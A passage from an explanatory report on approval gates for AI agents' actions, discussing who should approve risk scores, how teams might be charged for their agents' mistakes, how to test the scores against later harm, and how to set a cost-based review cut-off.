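To counter this incentive, the firm can have someone outside the team approve the scores. In its playbook, the World Economic Forum requires approval from both the owner of the deployment and a separate risk owner. The risk owner has the opposite incentive and may score too high, because people will blame them for a harmful mistake but probably not for 200 delayed refunds. The Forum also tells companies to set up a way to resolve disagreements when value, speed and risk conflict, which will take some of a senior manager's time.

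The firm could also charge each team for the reviewers' time and the cost of repairing its agent's mistakes. The team would then have a reason to avoid scores that are too low or too high. However, the sellers' lost sales don't appear in the firm's accounts unless someone estimates them, and the team would gain from a low estimate. Someone outside the team should make the estimate, preferably after talking to a few of the sellers.

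### Testing the scores against later harm

None of the studies or guidance discussed so far scored decisions on a checklist like this one and then measured how much harm remained after the mistakes. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but the cut-off of 5 and the equal weights for the five signals are guesses until one supports them.

Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their classification rules, and the software gave the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows the rules. They say they haven't shown that the system reduces harm in real use.

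A firm could run a small test of the signals on its own records. It would collect 200 past mistakes by its agents or employees and have two raters score each action from a description that leaves out what happened afterwards. Other employees would work out what each repair cost and what harm remained. The firm could then check whether the high-scoring mistakes were harder to undo, and whether the scores predicted this better than a simple rule such as requiring approval for every change.

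The result would still be uncertain. If 20 of the 200 mistakes did serious lasting harm, the marketplace's rule might have sent 18 of those 20, or 90%, to a reviewer. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The records also leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as a lost file that nobody has looked for yet.

Mistakes from before the firm introduced its approval gate are the best ones to use. Once reviewers start blocking high-scoring actions, nobody finds out what those actions would have cost, and most of the mistakes recorded after that will have scored low.

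The firm can use the same records to replace a guessed cut-off with one based on costs. Suppose a review costs $5 and 1% of actions are mistakes. If mistakes on actions with a total of 3 lose the firm $40 on average, the expected loss is 40 cents per action, and the firm should let the agent act without review. If mistakes on actions with a total of 4 lose $2,000 on average, the expected loss is $20 per action. Reviewing those actions is worthwhile if reviewers catch more than a quarter of the mistakes and rarely block a correct action, so a cut-off of 5 would be too high.
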